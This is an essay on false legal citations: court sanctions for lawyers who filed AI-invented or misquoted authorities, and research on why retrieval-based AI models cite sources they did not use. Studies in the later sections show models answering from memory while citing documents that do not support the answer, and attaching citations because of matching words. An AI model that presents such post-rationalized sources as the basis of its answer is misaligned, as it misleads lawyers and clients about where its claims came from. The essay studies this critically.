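The Divisional Court that heard *Ayinde* dealt with both invented and misused authorities in a second case, *Al-Haroun*, an £89.4 million claim against two Qatari financial companies. The solicitor had relied on legal research that his client did, partly with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities they put before the court, 18 did not exist. Many of the other 27 did not contain the words quoted from them, did not support the point, or were irrelevant. Mrs Justice Dias, who first read the papers, thought either kind of false authority could be explained only by a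 conscious attempt to mislead the court or an unacceptable failure to check. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator without distinguishing between the invented cases and the misused ones.

The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit took a similar view in March 2026 in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a group of appeals over a fireworks show in Tennessee. eDiscovery Today's *Vast Conspiracy Accusations Lead to Severe Sanctions in AI Hallucinations Case* (2026) quotes the opinion by Judge Bush (2026), who found that many of the cited cases did not exist, did not contain the quoted language, or did not discuss or support the proposition they were cited for. He counted these together with misstatements of the record as more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court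 fined the two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double its costs.

It is hard to know how much of that penalty was for the citations. The law firm Reminger reports that when the court asked the lawyers to explain themselves, they refused to give a substantive answer and accused it of harassment. They also lost the underlying appeals. The case shows that misgrounded citations can count as misconduct alongside invented ones, but it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a lawyer who apologized and whose statement of law was correct.

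The court did not expressly find that the lawyers had used AI. According to LawSites, the court's rule is that no filing should contain a citation, however generated, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. A lawyer can satisfy that rule with a post-rationalized citation, because the rule does not cover whether the assistant used the source.

A filing can also attribute invented quotations to a real source. In *State v. Coleman*, Judge Eugene Lucci (2026) considered a request to reopen the appeal of a man convicted of murder in Ohio. The request alleged misconduct in the prosecutor's closing argument and quoted inflammatory remarks attributed to the trial transcript. The prosecutor's office could not find the remarks, and one of the page references led to the court reporter's signature page. The defence lawyer, William Norman, admitted that a paralegal had uploaded the draft to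 ChatGPT, which invented the quotations, and that he had failed to catch them.

Norman could not argue that he had been right in substance, because the prosecutor had said nothing of the kind. His side argued instead that the system had worked as intended, since the fabrication was discovered and did no damage. Lucci answered that, by this logic, no court could ever punish a fraud once it was discovered. The prosecutor's office had spent 32.1 staff hours on the matter. The request had also falsely accused a real person of misconduct and implied that the trial judge and two sets of defence lawyers had let it pass.

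Norman then made things worse. He never withdrew the request, and when the court denied it, he appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court without mentioning the invented quotations. He offered the court a new AI policy for his firm that still contained the placeholder "[Insert Date]". Lucci and one colleague fined him $2,000, with credit for the $2,000 he had already agreed to pay the prosecutor's office. They also removed him from the case, referred him for discipline, and ordered him to write four letters of apology and, for two years, to certify the accuracy of everything he files in any Ohio court. They allowed his client to file a new request through another lawyer.

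### Whether the penalties fit the harm

In *Reasonable or Overreach* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, think that Manasco went too far in Alabama. They point out that the motions did not misstate the law and dealt with routine matters, and that the only burden on the other side was finding and reporting the errors. They would have preferred an award of costs or fees for that work. They also object that two of the three lawyers did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

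The paper compares the decision with two others from 2025. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers corrected two false citations a judge had asked about but resubmitted the brief with others still in it. The judge denied the relief they wanted and made their firms pay about $31,000, but did not penalize or name the individual lawyers. In *In re Martin*, the court imposed a $5,500 fine and required a training course on AI.

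Artigliere and Hamilton want judges to score each case as high, medium or low on four matters: the harm done, how culpable each lawyer was, how fully the lawyers put things right, and what it would take to deter others. Only high scores would justify removing a lawyer from a case. A correct statement of law would normally lower the score for harm, an allowance Manasco refused to make. But Artigliere and Hamilton call Reeves's conduct "unquestionably wrong" and dispute the severity of the sanction, not whether a correct proposition makes a false citation acceptable.

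It seems reasonable to give some discount for a false citation when the law it supports is correct, because it is much less likely to lead a judge to decide a case wrongly than one attached to bad law. But to apply the discount, the judge has to find out whether the law was correct, which means doing the research that the citation should have made unnecessary. Ritchie faced this problem when Forey offered him *Kelly* without a copy.

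Much of the harm that courts describe also does not depend on whether the lawyer stated the law correctly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision that both Manasco's order and Sharp's judgment quote, a New York judge listed the opponent's wasted time and money, the court's wasted time, the client's loss of arguments based on real precedents, and damage to the reputations of judges whose names appeared on fake opinions. In *Withers*, the false citations prevented the court from ruling on a motion that might have ended the case, and the trial set for March 2026 did not take place. A fee award can compensate an opponent for wasted hours, but it can't restore the court's time or a lost trial date.

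The courts are less convincing on deterrence. Manasco noted that earlier penalties had mostly been fines of a few thousand dollars or less, and reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. But the number of cases could rise because more lawyers use AI. Artigliere and Hamilton similarly compare the number of reported incidents with the millions of documents filed in American courts each year. Neither side has the figures needed to settle the question, which are how often lawyers who use AI file false citations and whether that rate changes after heavier penalties.

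Individual cases do give Manasco some support. Norman had already agreed to pay the Ohio prosecutor's office $2,000 when he filed a motion in another court that still contained an offer from ChatGPT to draft the next section. He said he had filed an early draft by accident, and he later withdrew it. In his case, a modest payment and a public hearing had not been enough to prevent another mistake.

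Judges disagree about how seriously to treat false citations. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, whom Artigliere and Hamilton quote, thinks many of his colleagues have overreacted, and jokes that "lawyers have been hallucinating well before AI". To him, missing an AI error is not wholly different from missing one by a first-year lawyer. Sharp makes a similar comparison with a trainee, but to argue that the lawyer's duty to check is as strict as ever. In *Coleman*, Judge John Eklund agreed with the fine and the referral but dissented from the other penalties, because he thought only the Ohio Supreme Court could discipline lawyers for breaking professional rules. Courts have nevertheless continued to impose severe penalties. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026, five days before the *Withers* order, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*.

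### Trust in the lawyer and trust in the tool

When judges in these cases write about trust, they usually mean trust in the lawyer. Dias wrote that the administration of justice depends on courts being able to rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before them. A false citation gives a judge reason to doubt the rest of the brief, because it shows that the person who signed it did not read what she cited.

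Judges often criticize the software much less harshly than the lawyers who rely on it. Judge Lucci wrote that he did not mean to condemn the use of AI, which he expects to become a normal part of legal practice. Judge Sharp called AI a powerful technology and a useful tool in litigation, although she considered the chatbots freely available in June 2025 incapable of reliable legal research. Neither judge had to decide whether lawyers who check a tool's output should stop using it if it gives the right answer with the wrong source.

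The lawyers' later conduct suggests that being caught doesn't always destroy trust in the tool. Wilson apologized to the Mississippi court in January 2026. According to the *Withers* order, she filed two more unverified AI-generated documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that March, again citing nonexistent cases. Norman also kept using ChatGPT after his hearing, although his lawyer had told the court that he now personally checked every quotation against the transcript.

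Clients may also be forgiving. In *Johnson*, the Alabama Attorney General's office was very concerned about the false citations but told the court that the head of the practice group remained its counsel of choice. These cases involve only a few people, who came to a court's attention because they had not checked their citations. The judgments would not include a lawyer who found a bad citation before filing and stopped using the tool because of it.

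## How a correct answer comes to cite the wrong source

Matthew Reeves decided which legal points to make, then asked ChatGPT for cases to support them. An AI assistant can also write its answer first and find citations afterward, and the reader usually can't tell. An assistant that works from documents searches a collection, selects a few passages, writes an answer and attaches citations. It can introduce a wrong source at any of these steps and still answer correctly, because the right information may come from another passage or the model's memory.

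### From search to citation

Most systems split documents into passages before searching them, which separates each passage from the rest of its document. In the leases for the 200 rented flats that the company is buying, clause 14 is almost identical, and the passage containing it may include neither the tenant's name nor the address. A search for one tenant's notice period can then return her neighbour's clause. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) calls this document-level retrieval mismatch and attributes it mainly to the lost context. If both leases require 45 days, the answer is correct but cites the wrong lease.

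Splitting a document into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a study of long legal documents, used passages of uniform size and warns that this may split up key context. One passage might end with "the tenant shall give 45 days' notice" and the next begin with "except as Schedule 2 provides". An assistant that receives only the first passage can quote it accurately and answer that the tenant must give 45 days' notice. If Schedule 2 doesn't apply, that answer is correct, but the cited passage doesn't establish it because the exception is missing.

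Sometimes the search misses the right provision altogether. The model may well still answer correctly from memory, for example by recalling the 21-day period in Rule 11. *StrucChunk* (2026) states that no model can produce a correct answer in this situation, which is nearly true for questions about a client's own lease but not for a rule the model remembers. A model that answers from memory has no proper source to cite, so if its instructions require a citation after every sentence, it has to pick one from whatever the search returned.

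Selection further limits which passages the model can cite. Wallat and colleagues retrieved 30 passages for each question, reranked them with a second program and gave the model the top five. In such a system, the model never receives the passage ranked sixth, even if it is the clause itself and the passage ranked third is only a letter that mentions the clause.

The citation is supposed to show whether the model's sentence came from a passage or from memory, since the sentence itself doesn't. Some systems have the model write the citation, while others use a separate program. *CiteFix* (2025) describes a program that splits an answer into points and matches each one to the most similar retrieved documents. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tests a method that splits both the answer and the documents into sentences before comparing them. Such programs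 find text that resembles the answer. For "the tenant must give 45 days' notice", good matches would include clause 14, the same clause in the superseded draft, and perhaps a letter from the landlord's agent.

### Three orders of work

An assistant can answer first and then search for support. The model would write "45 days" without the tenant's file, and the system would then look for a matching clause. Alternatively, the model can read the lease and write "45 days", after which a separate search finds a clause to attach. The model can also cite while writing, generating "clause 14" along with "45 days".

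Wallat and colleagues describe citations that a system adds after the answer as "unfaithful to the model by design". This is true if the model answered before the search, because it had not received clause 14 and the copy in the file can't have influenced the answer. The description is a little too strong if the model read the lease first. The model may well have relied on clause 14, and the later search may return it. But the search only looks for a passage that agrees with the finished answer, so it may instead return one the model didn't use.

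Wrong citations come more from matching sources by resemblance than from adding citations after the answer is written. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model, which requires extra computation. *ContextCite* (2024) scores each part of the supplied text by its importance in generating the response. Because these methods look for what caused the answer, they could in principle identify the passage the model relied on.

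Citing while writing doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the model predicts a citation the way it predicts any other text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, examines how citations are produced by Command R+, a model Cohere trained specifically for RAG. Command R+ first picks the documents it will cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with citations. It cited every document it had picked in 820 answers, only some of them in 522, and documents it had not picked in 12. The researchers treat this process as citing directly, although drafting an answer before adding citations is arguably closer to reading, answering and then citing.

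It is hard to tell which order is most common in practice. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of published methods, found that 58% of the methods that use outside documents retrieve them before writing and 18% afterwards. But a system that retrieves first may still add its citations last, and legal vendors may not follow the published methods.

### What makes a citation faithful

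Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one where the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement.

The retrieval condition is stricter than a lawyer might expect. A model might cite *Pavelic* accurately from its training even though the search did not return it. That citation fails the definition, although a lawyer who opened the case would find what she needed.

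The 2025 version changes the other two conditions to apply to the whole claim, not just the words beside the citation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about the biggest penguin, with a citation after the word "tallest". The claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, so a document that merely contains "tallest" doesn't support it.

Causal effect is the hardest condition to test, because the text of an answer doesn't show which documents influenced it. The researchers propose two checks that a faithful citation should pass, though passing both would not prove that it is faithful. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or get the answer from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same.

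Changing the tenant's lease to 60 days is a version of the first check, and its result can be ambiguous. A model that still answers "45 days" may not have used the lease at all, or it may have used the lease when the figure looked normal and relied on memory when it didn't. Deleting clause 14 can be ambiguous too. If the lease and the model's memory both give 45 days, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even though both may have contributed to it.

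### The planting test

For the second check, Wallat and colleagues added words from an answer to an unrelated passage. They used Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then appended "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added that passage to the documents and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two. The Nixon passage doesn't mention the film, so the model apparently cited it just because it contained the same words as the answer.

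When the researchers planted words in random passages, the model cited the passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 55% (290 of 525) for passages the model had already cited for something else, and 57% (273 of 476) for passages it had judged relevant but had not cited.

The highest figure in the 2024 abstract, "up to 57% of the citations", is the share of planted passages that attracted a citation in the condition with the highest rate, although it sounds like the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It excludes cases in which the model did not repeat its original statement. The researchers had planted words in 702 passages, and the 273 counted as cited are 39% of those. The exclusion was reasonable, since they couldn't compare citations for a statement that had disappeared, but they did not report how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted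 words. The figure is best treated as a historical result for one model, which shows that the behaviour exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

For the 2025 version, Wallat and colleagues checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answer. When they gave the model only one of these passages, it reproduced the original statement in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% for passages it had originally cited. Most planted passages therefore probably did not contain the claim. However, the researchers had expected a bigger gap, and the low rate for the originally cited passages shows how easily the model's answers changed with the documents.

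### Khan and Bhuyan's control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the planting test and added the missing comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, compared with 104 billion for Command R+. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

In one test, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and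 still supported the answer.

They did this for every usable sentence, always planting the four consecutive words with the most letters. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the old one, and checked whether it cited the passage with the planted words. To see how much of the result was due to planting, they subtracted the rate without it:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

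In the main test, the researchers planted four words in passages that the model had received but had not cited for that sentence. The second term is zero by design in this test, because removing the words restores the original input and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. In another test, they used passages borrowed from unrelated questions, where the second term could have been larger. Without planted words, the model and its three trained variants cited these passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

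The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. On Natural Questions, all 69 such passages were cited somewhere in the answer without planting, compared with 58 (84%) after planting, so the attributable rate was minus 16 percentage points. When the researchers counted only citations for the right sentence, the rate was 13%. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the specific statement, so this problem may not affect their 55%.

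Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the attributable rates in the main test.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
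| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ detectably from the original model on any dataset. R-Search did worse on all four, but only the 3-point rise on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The likely explanation is that the reward did not depend on the citations, so an agent that found the right answer received the same reward whether it cited the right passage or the wrong one.

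The study could have missed a modest improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, and on Natural Questions a fall of that size would have halved the rate. The researchers also turned off the agents' search so that every model had the same passages. Training might still affect citations when an agent chooses its own documents. The agents had also received extra training on search data, so comparing them with the original model doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

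The paper describes the results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was about one in eleven. More importantly, the test measures how easily planted words induce a citation, and ordinary documents contain no planted words. In the Batman example, the original citation of passage 1 may have been faithful. The test also misses cases where a model answers from memory and then cites the right article regardless of planted words. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

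Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing passage 4 might be following its instructions. It was told to answer from the passages, and after planting, passage 4 does contain the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. It seems weak for the Batman case, where passage 1 was a much better source, but could be stronger where the planted words make up most of the claim.

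None of the questions were legal, and the model is small by current standards. The same model's rate differed fivefold between HAGRID and RAGTruth, which suggests that it depends heavily on the documents and may not hold for leases or judgments. But legal files contain natural equivalents of the planted words, because drafts, letters and opposing briefs repeat the wording of the disputed clause or case, often without having any authority themselves.

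### Cited answers that came from memory

The planting tests show that citations move, but not where the answers came from. In the Batman example, the model could have taken "Heath Ledger" from passage 1 or from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where answers came from by changing the documents. They chose a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory. In one case, the altered passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model wrote that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

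Across six models with up to about 15 billion weights, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from the model's memory rather than the passages. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Readers therefore can't take a citation as a sign that the model used the document.

The rates depend on how the researchers changed the number. At first they changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the real year. Correcting this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate fell further, to 4.6%, when they moved years by only two to five, probably because the false dates were more plausible.

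Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify which answers came from memory, using programs that check whether a passage supports a statement, but the programs did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it wrote. That doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from the passages. The cited passages no longer supported the answers, and the programs should have detected the mismatch. The explanation does give a good reason to expect such programs to fail in ordinary use, where a post-rationalized citation to clause 14 really does support "45 days".

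ContextCite also did no better than chance in their test, though they tried it on only one model. Methods like this remove parts of the supplied text and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. But if the model can get the same answer from memory or another passage, removing the passage it used may change that likelihood very little.

### Looking inside one model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a model that produce citations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions with one document each, and told the model to cite the document only if it used it. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the document was either "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or an irrelevant sentence with a similar structure. They then copied the model's internal values from one run into the other, a small part at a time. After each change, they measured whether the model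 had become more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence.

The model processes text in a series of layers, and the early ones seemed to register that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was the same in both. Later layers combined this information with other signals. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing, but no single component could fully restore it.

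The internal values at the answer were not among the most decisive for the citation, although they should matter a great deal if the model cites a document because it took "Kampala" from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside answering and relies heavily on matching names. The Batman result is consistent with this, since the cartoon summary and the question both mention Batman and the Joker. Matching names would be a poor guide in a legal file, where a signed lease and its superseded draft name the same landlord and tenant.

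The study doesn't show that the two processes are separate, because the researchers did not trace how the model produces its answers. They tested only one small model, and when it had a single document, it only had to decide whether to cite, not which document to cite. When the researchers strengthened the same components on 6,808 questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. So the components do affect citing in harder tasks, but the model still rarely cited the right documents.

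### Whether a lawyer should care what the model used

Lawyers often reach a conclusion before they look for authority. When a client wants to enforce a contract, her lawyer may conclude that it is enforceable and then look for cases that support that view. This is acceptable if the cases do support it. Reeves went wrong by citing cases he had not read. If he had found and read five real ones, it would not have mattered that he wrote the argument first. Rule 11 does not require lawyers to get their ideas from the authorities they cite.

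In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that support an output from sources that caused it. They list question answering among the uses that need only supporting sources, but they want both kinds for legal documents that a model drafts. Supporting sources help to check that the draft follows local law, and causal sources show which documents it borrows from. By causal sources they mean documents from the model's training, but the point also applies to a firm's own precedents. If a lawyer representing a tenant learns that a clause came from a lease written for a landlord, she will know to look for terms that hurt her client.

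Citing afterwards may even produce better support. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add or check citations after a draft. Human assessors found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the outputs with later citations, against 69% of the others. The researchers recommend citing afterwards as the default for high-stakes work. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found fewer of the expected citations (27% against 74%). These results come mostly from one 8-billion-parameter model, and they compare whole methods, so the order of work may not explain the difference. Still, a lawyer who wants sources that support the answer can't assume that citing while writing is better for her, even if it is more likely to be faithful.

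A common reply is that an assistant that searches for support for an answer it already has will miss authority on the other side. Suppose the model's answer is that a clause is enforceable, and the system then searches for cases enforcing such clauses. It might return three good ones but omit a later decision that refused enforcement. All three citations would be accurate, but the lawyer would still be badly informed. A human advocate who starts from a conclusion knows that she is arguing one side, usually tries to find what her opponent will cite, and may have a duty to disclose it.

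This is a serious risk, but it comes from the search, not from the lack of causal influence. An assistant that reads first will also miss the later decision if the search ranks that decision sixth and the model receives only five passages. An assistant that answers first could run a second search for cases that contradict its answer. None of these experiments measured how often either order misses contrary authority, so it is unclear how much reading first would help.

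The other reply is that a post-rationalized citation misleads the reader about the basis of the answer. This matters more in a lease review than in a brief. A brief is openly an argument, and a judge doesn't treat its citations as a record of how the lawyer reached her view. A lease review is supposed to report what is in the leases, so someone who reads "45 days (clause 14)" will assume that the answer would have been different if clause 14 had been different. If the model wrote "45 days" from memory, that assumption is wrong, and the reader may check fewer of the other leases than she should.

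Wallat and colleagues suggest that an assistant answering from memory should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as its source. Omitting it would deprive a lawyer of a pointer to a clause that does support the answer. It would be more useful to keep the citation and add that the answer came from memory, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. When Abbas and colleagues tried to flag answers from memory, fewer than half of the flags were right, even for the model on which the method worked best. That might be good enough in a lease review, where checking a false alarm takes a minute and failing to flag an answer from memory could do much more harm.

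Causal influence also matters when the answer looks wrong. Suppose the assistant answers "60 days" and cites clause 14, which gives 45. The lawyer can see that the clause doesn't support the answer, but she still needs to know where the 60 came from. If it came from the model's memory, the same error may appear in its answers about other leases. If it came from an amendment elsewhere in the folder, 60 days may be right, and the assistant should have cited the amendment.

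## When the document disagrees with what the model remembers

An assistant that answers from memory gets a tenant's notice period right if her lease contains the usual term. Suppose most leases in her city require 30 days' notice, but clause 14 of hers requires 45. The assistant answers "30 days" and cites clause 14. It may have recalled the usual figure and attached the clause that deals with notice, a process that would give the right answer for a typical lease. If the tenant relies on this answer, she gives notice 15 days too late.

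Researchers call a disagreement between a document and the model's memory a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from a conflict between two supplied documents, such as a signed lease and a draft with a different figure. A context-memory conflict also differs from a conflict within the model's memory, where the model answers the same question differently when someone rewords it.

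### Testing with altered documents

To test for this conflict, researchers first ask the model a question without any document and record its answer. They then supply a document that contains a different answer and ask again. The model can repeat the document's version, repeat its own, or do neither, for example by pointing out that the two disagree. The override rate is the share of conflicts in which memory wins:

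override rate = answers that repeat the model's memory ÷ questions on which the document and the memory conflict

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the notice period in each of 50 leases for different kinds of property, without attaching the leases. The model guesses "30 days" for 40 and declines to guess for the other ten. The researcher then changes the notice period to 45 days in every lease and asks again with the lease attached. For the 40 leases that now conflict with the model's guess, the model answers "45 days" for 34, "30 days" for four, and mentions both figures without choosing for the other two. The override rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%. Dividing by all 50 leases would give 8% but would include ten leases for which the model had no remembered answer to repeat.

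Some researchers use "override rate" in the opposite sense, to mean how often the document overrides the model's memory. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) uses it this way when describing an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which models replaced their own knowledge with the retrieved text about 60% of the time. A lawyer usually wants the model to do this.

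Early results seemed to contradict each other. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, recounts that Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one and found that models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead used fluent passages that argued for the false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata explains that a passage with a swapped name no longer makes sense because the rest of it still describes the original person. The models were also from different years, which may account for part of the gap. A lease can have the same flaw as the swapped passages if the parties change clause 14 to 45 days but a later clause still refers to "the 30-day period".

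Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 trivia questions, mostly about who directed or wrote a work. Each model received one sentence asserting a false answer. When the sentence came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and received the sentence later in the same conversation, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, so they overrode it at most about 15% and 16% of the time. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 94.6% of the time on the most obscure subjects but only 71.0% on the best-known ones.

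A lawyer who asks how much notice tenants usually give, and then uploads the lease, creates much the same situation as that second version. Uploading the lease in a new conversation would probably be safer.

Instructions made the biggest difference. All five models repeated the document's false answer almost every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still included, GPT-5.5 repeated the false answer 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still did so 70.8% of the time. How often a document overrides what a model remembers therefore depends on the product's instructions as well as on the model.

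These results are reassuring for a lease review, but one blunt sentence is much easier to follow than a clause on page 30. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, which used longer passages, smaller models sometimes kept to the number they remembered. Augenstein also reports that models are least influenced by a supplied text when the fact changes over time. Jeripity Venkata's questions are mostly about facts that never change, but legislatures regularly amend statutes.

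### Amended statutes

In February 2025 a German tenant objects by email to her landlord's notice of termination. The law used to require a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. A model trained before the change may tell her that her objection is invalid.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested models on 312 German questions of this kind, which another model wrote and legal experts checked. On the 115 questions about recent amendments, they used two models whose training data ended before the changes. From memory, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the correct outcome on 24% of these questions and ChatGPT-5.1 on 40%. Claude's failures include 22 questions it declined to answer. When a search supplied the provisions as they stood on the relevant date, both models scored between 83% and 87%, so outdated training data did not usually prevent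 them from applying the new text.

The correct outcomes from memory were mostly luck. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as valid or invalid, and neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any of the 115. Even with the statute supplied, the reasoning was fully correct only about half the time. A lawyer who checked only the conclusions would have greatly overestimated both models.

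Courts generally apply the law in force when the events happened, so an assistant can't solve this by always preferring the newest law. A Chinese court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016, for example, may have to apply the law that preceded the Civil Code of 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts and claims from Chinese civil cases and asked which provisions governed. All nine scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the older statutes did. Applying the newer law to an older case accounted for between 69% and 94% of their errors.

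The models had learned the older law. When shown a provision and asked which version it came from, they answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Hints about choosing the right version raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from under 3% to between 10% and 15%.

Models can also favor old law over new. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI tools on Indian contract law. GPT-5.2 answered every question correctly in two categories of settled doctrine, but only seven of the ten cases about specific performance and a 2018 amendment. Its errors tended to reproduce the law from before the amendment. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of the effect. Still, a developer who corrected for a preference for new law in China might make an Indian assistant worse.

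Web search does not reliably solve this problem. In the German study, models with web search did much better on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because searches usually return the current version of a statute. Prior and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the date as a strict condition and exclude any version that was not in force on that date.

### Overruled precedents

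A statute database can replace an amended section, but the text of a court opinion stays the same after a later court overrules it. Lawyers therefore use citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite. Their legal editors track how later courts treat each case, and coloured flags warn of negative treatment (*Validate Your Authority*, 2026). *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The researchers considered searching all case law but decided it would be too unreliable for defence lawyers without information about which cases were still good law.

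When a case has been overruled, the model's memory may be more accurate than the document. If an assistant receives *Pavelic* alone, for example, only its memory of the later change to Rule 11 can keep it from answering that courts can't sanction law firms.

Recognizing that a case has been overruled should be easier when the model has the later opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier cases, and asked which cases those were. The best of the five 2025 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named all the overruled cases correctly for 73% of the 236 opinions. GPT-5 did so for 82% of opinions since 1954 but 35% of those before 1882, though there were only 17 in that earlier group. Some errors came from the length of the opinions, which had a median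 of about 17,600 words. But Gemini Flash-Lite once named *Miles v. Graham*, a case that appears nowhere in the opinion it was given, so the name presumably came from memory.

### Unusual contract terms

Training can teach a model what parties usually agree to, but not what a particular client negotiated. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked models and people to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. They were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was idiosyncratic.

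Arbel and Hoffman treat this as good news for judges who have to fill gaps in contracts. It is more worrying for contract review, because a model can produce most normal terms without reading them. An assistant that relied heavily on what contracts usually say could therefore score well on a test of ordinary contracts, and its mistakes would be concentrated in the terms the parties had negotiated. The experiment doesn't show how often models misread an unusual clause that they can see. When the researchers changed other terms in the contracts, the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the predictions depended at least partly on the text.

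### Foreign law that resembles better-known law

Legal systems often answer the same question in similar ways, which makes them easy to confuse. If a 16-year-old buys an online membership, in China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in Germany it may depend on a legal representative's consent or later approval, and in California the minor may be able to cancel it. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about such situations under all three systems in *CrossLex*. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% correctly when the question concerned one named system. When it had to match conclusions from a pool to their legal systems, it got the whole set right only 43.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell much less, from 98.3% to 86.9%.

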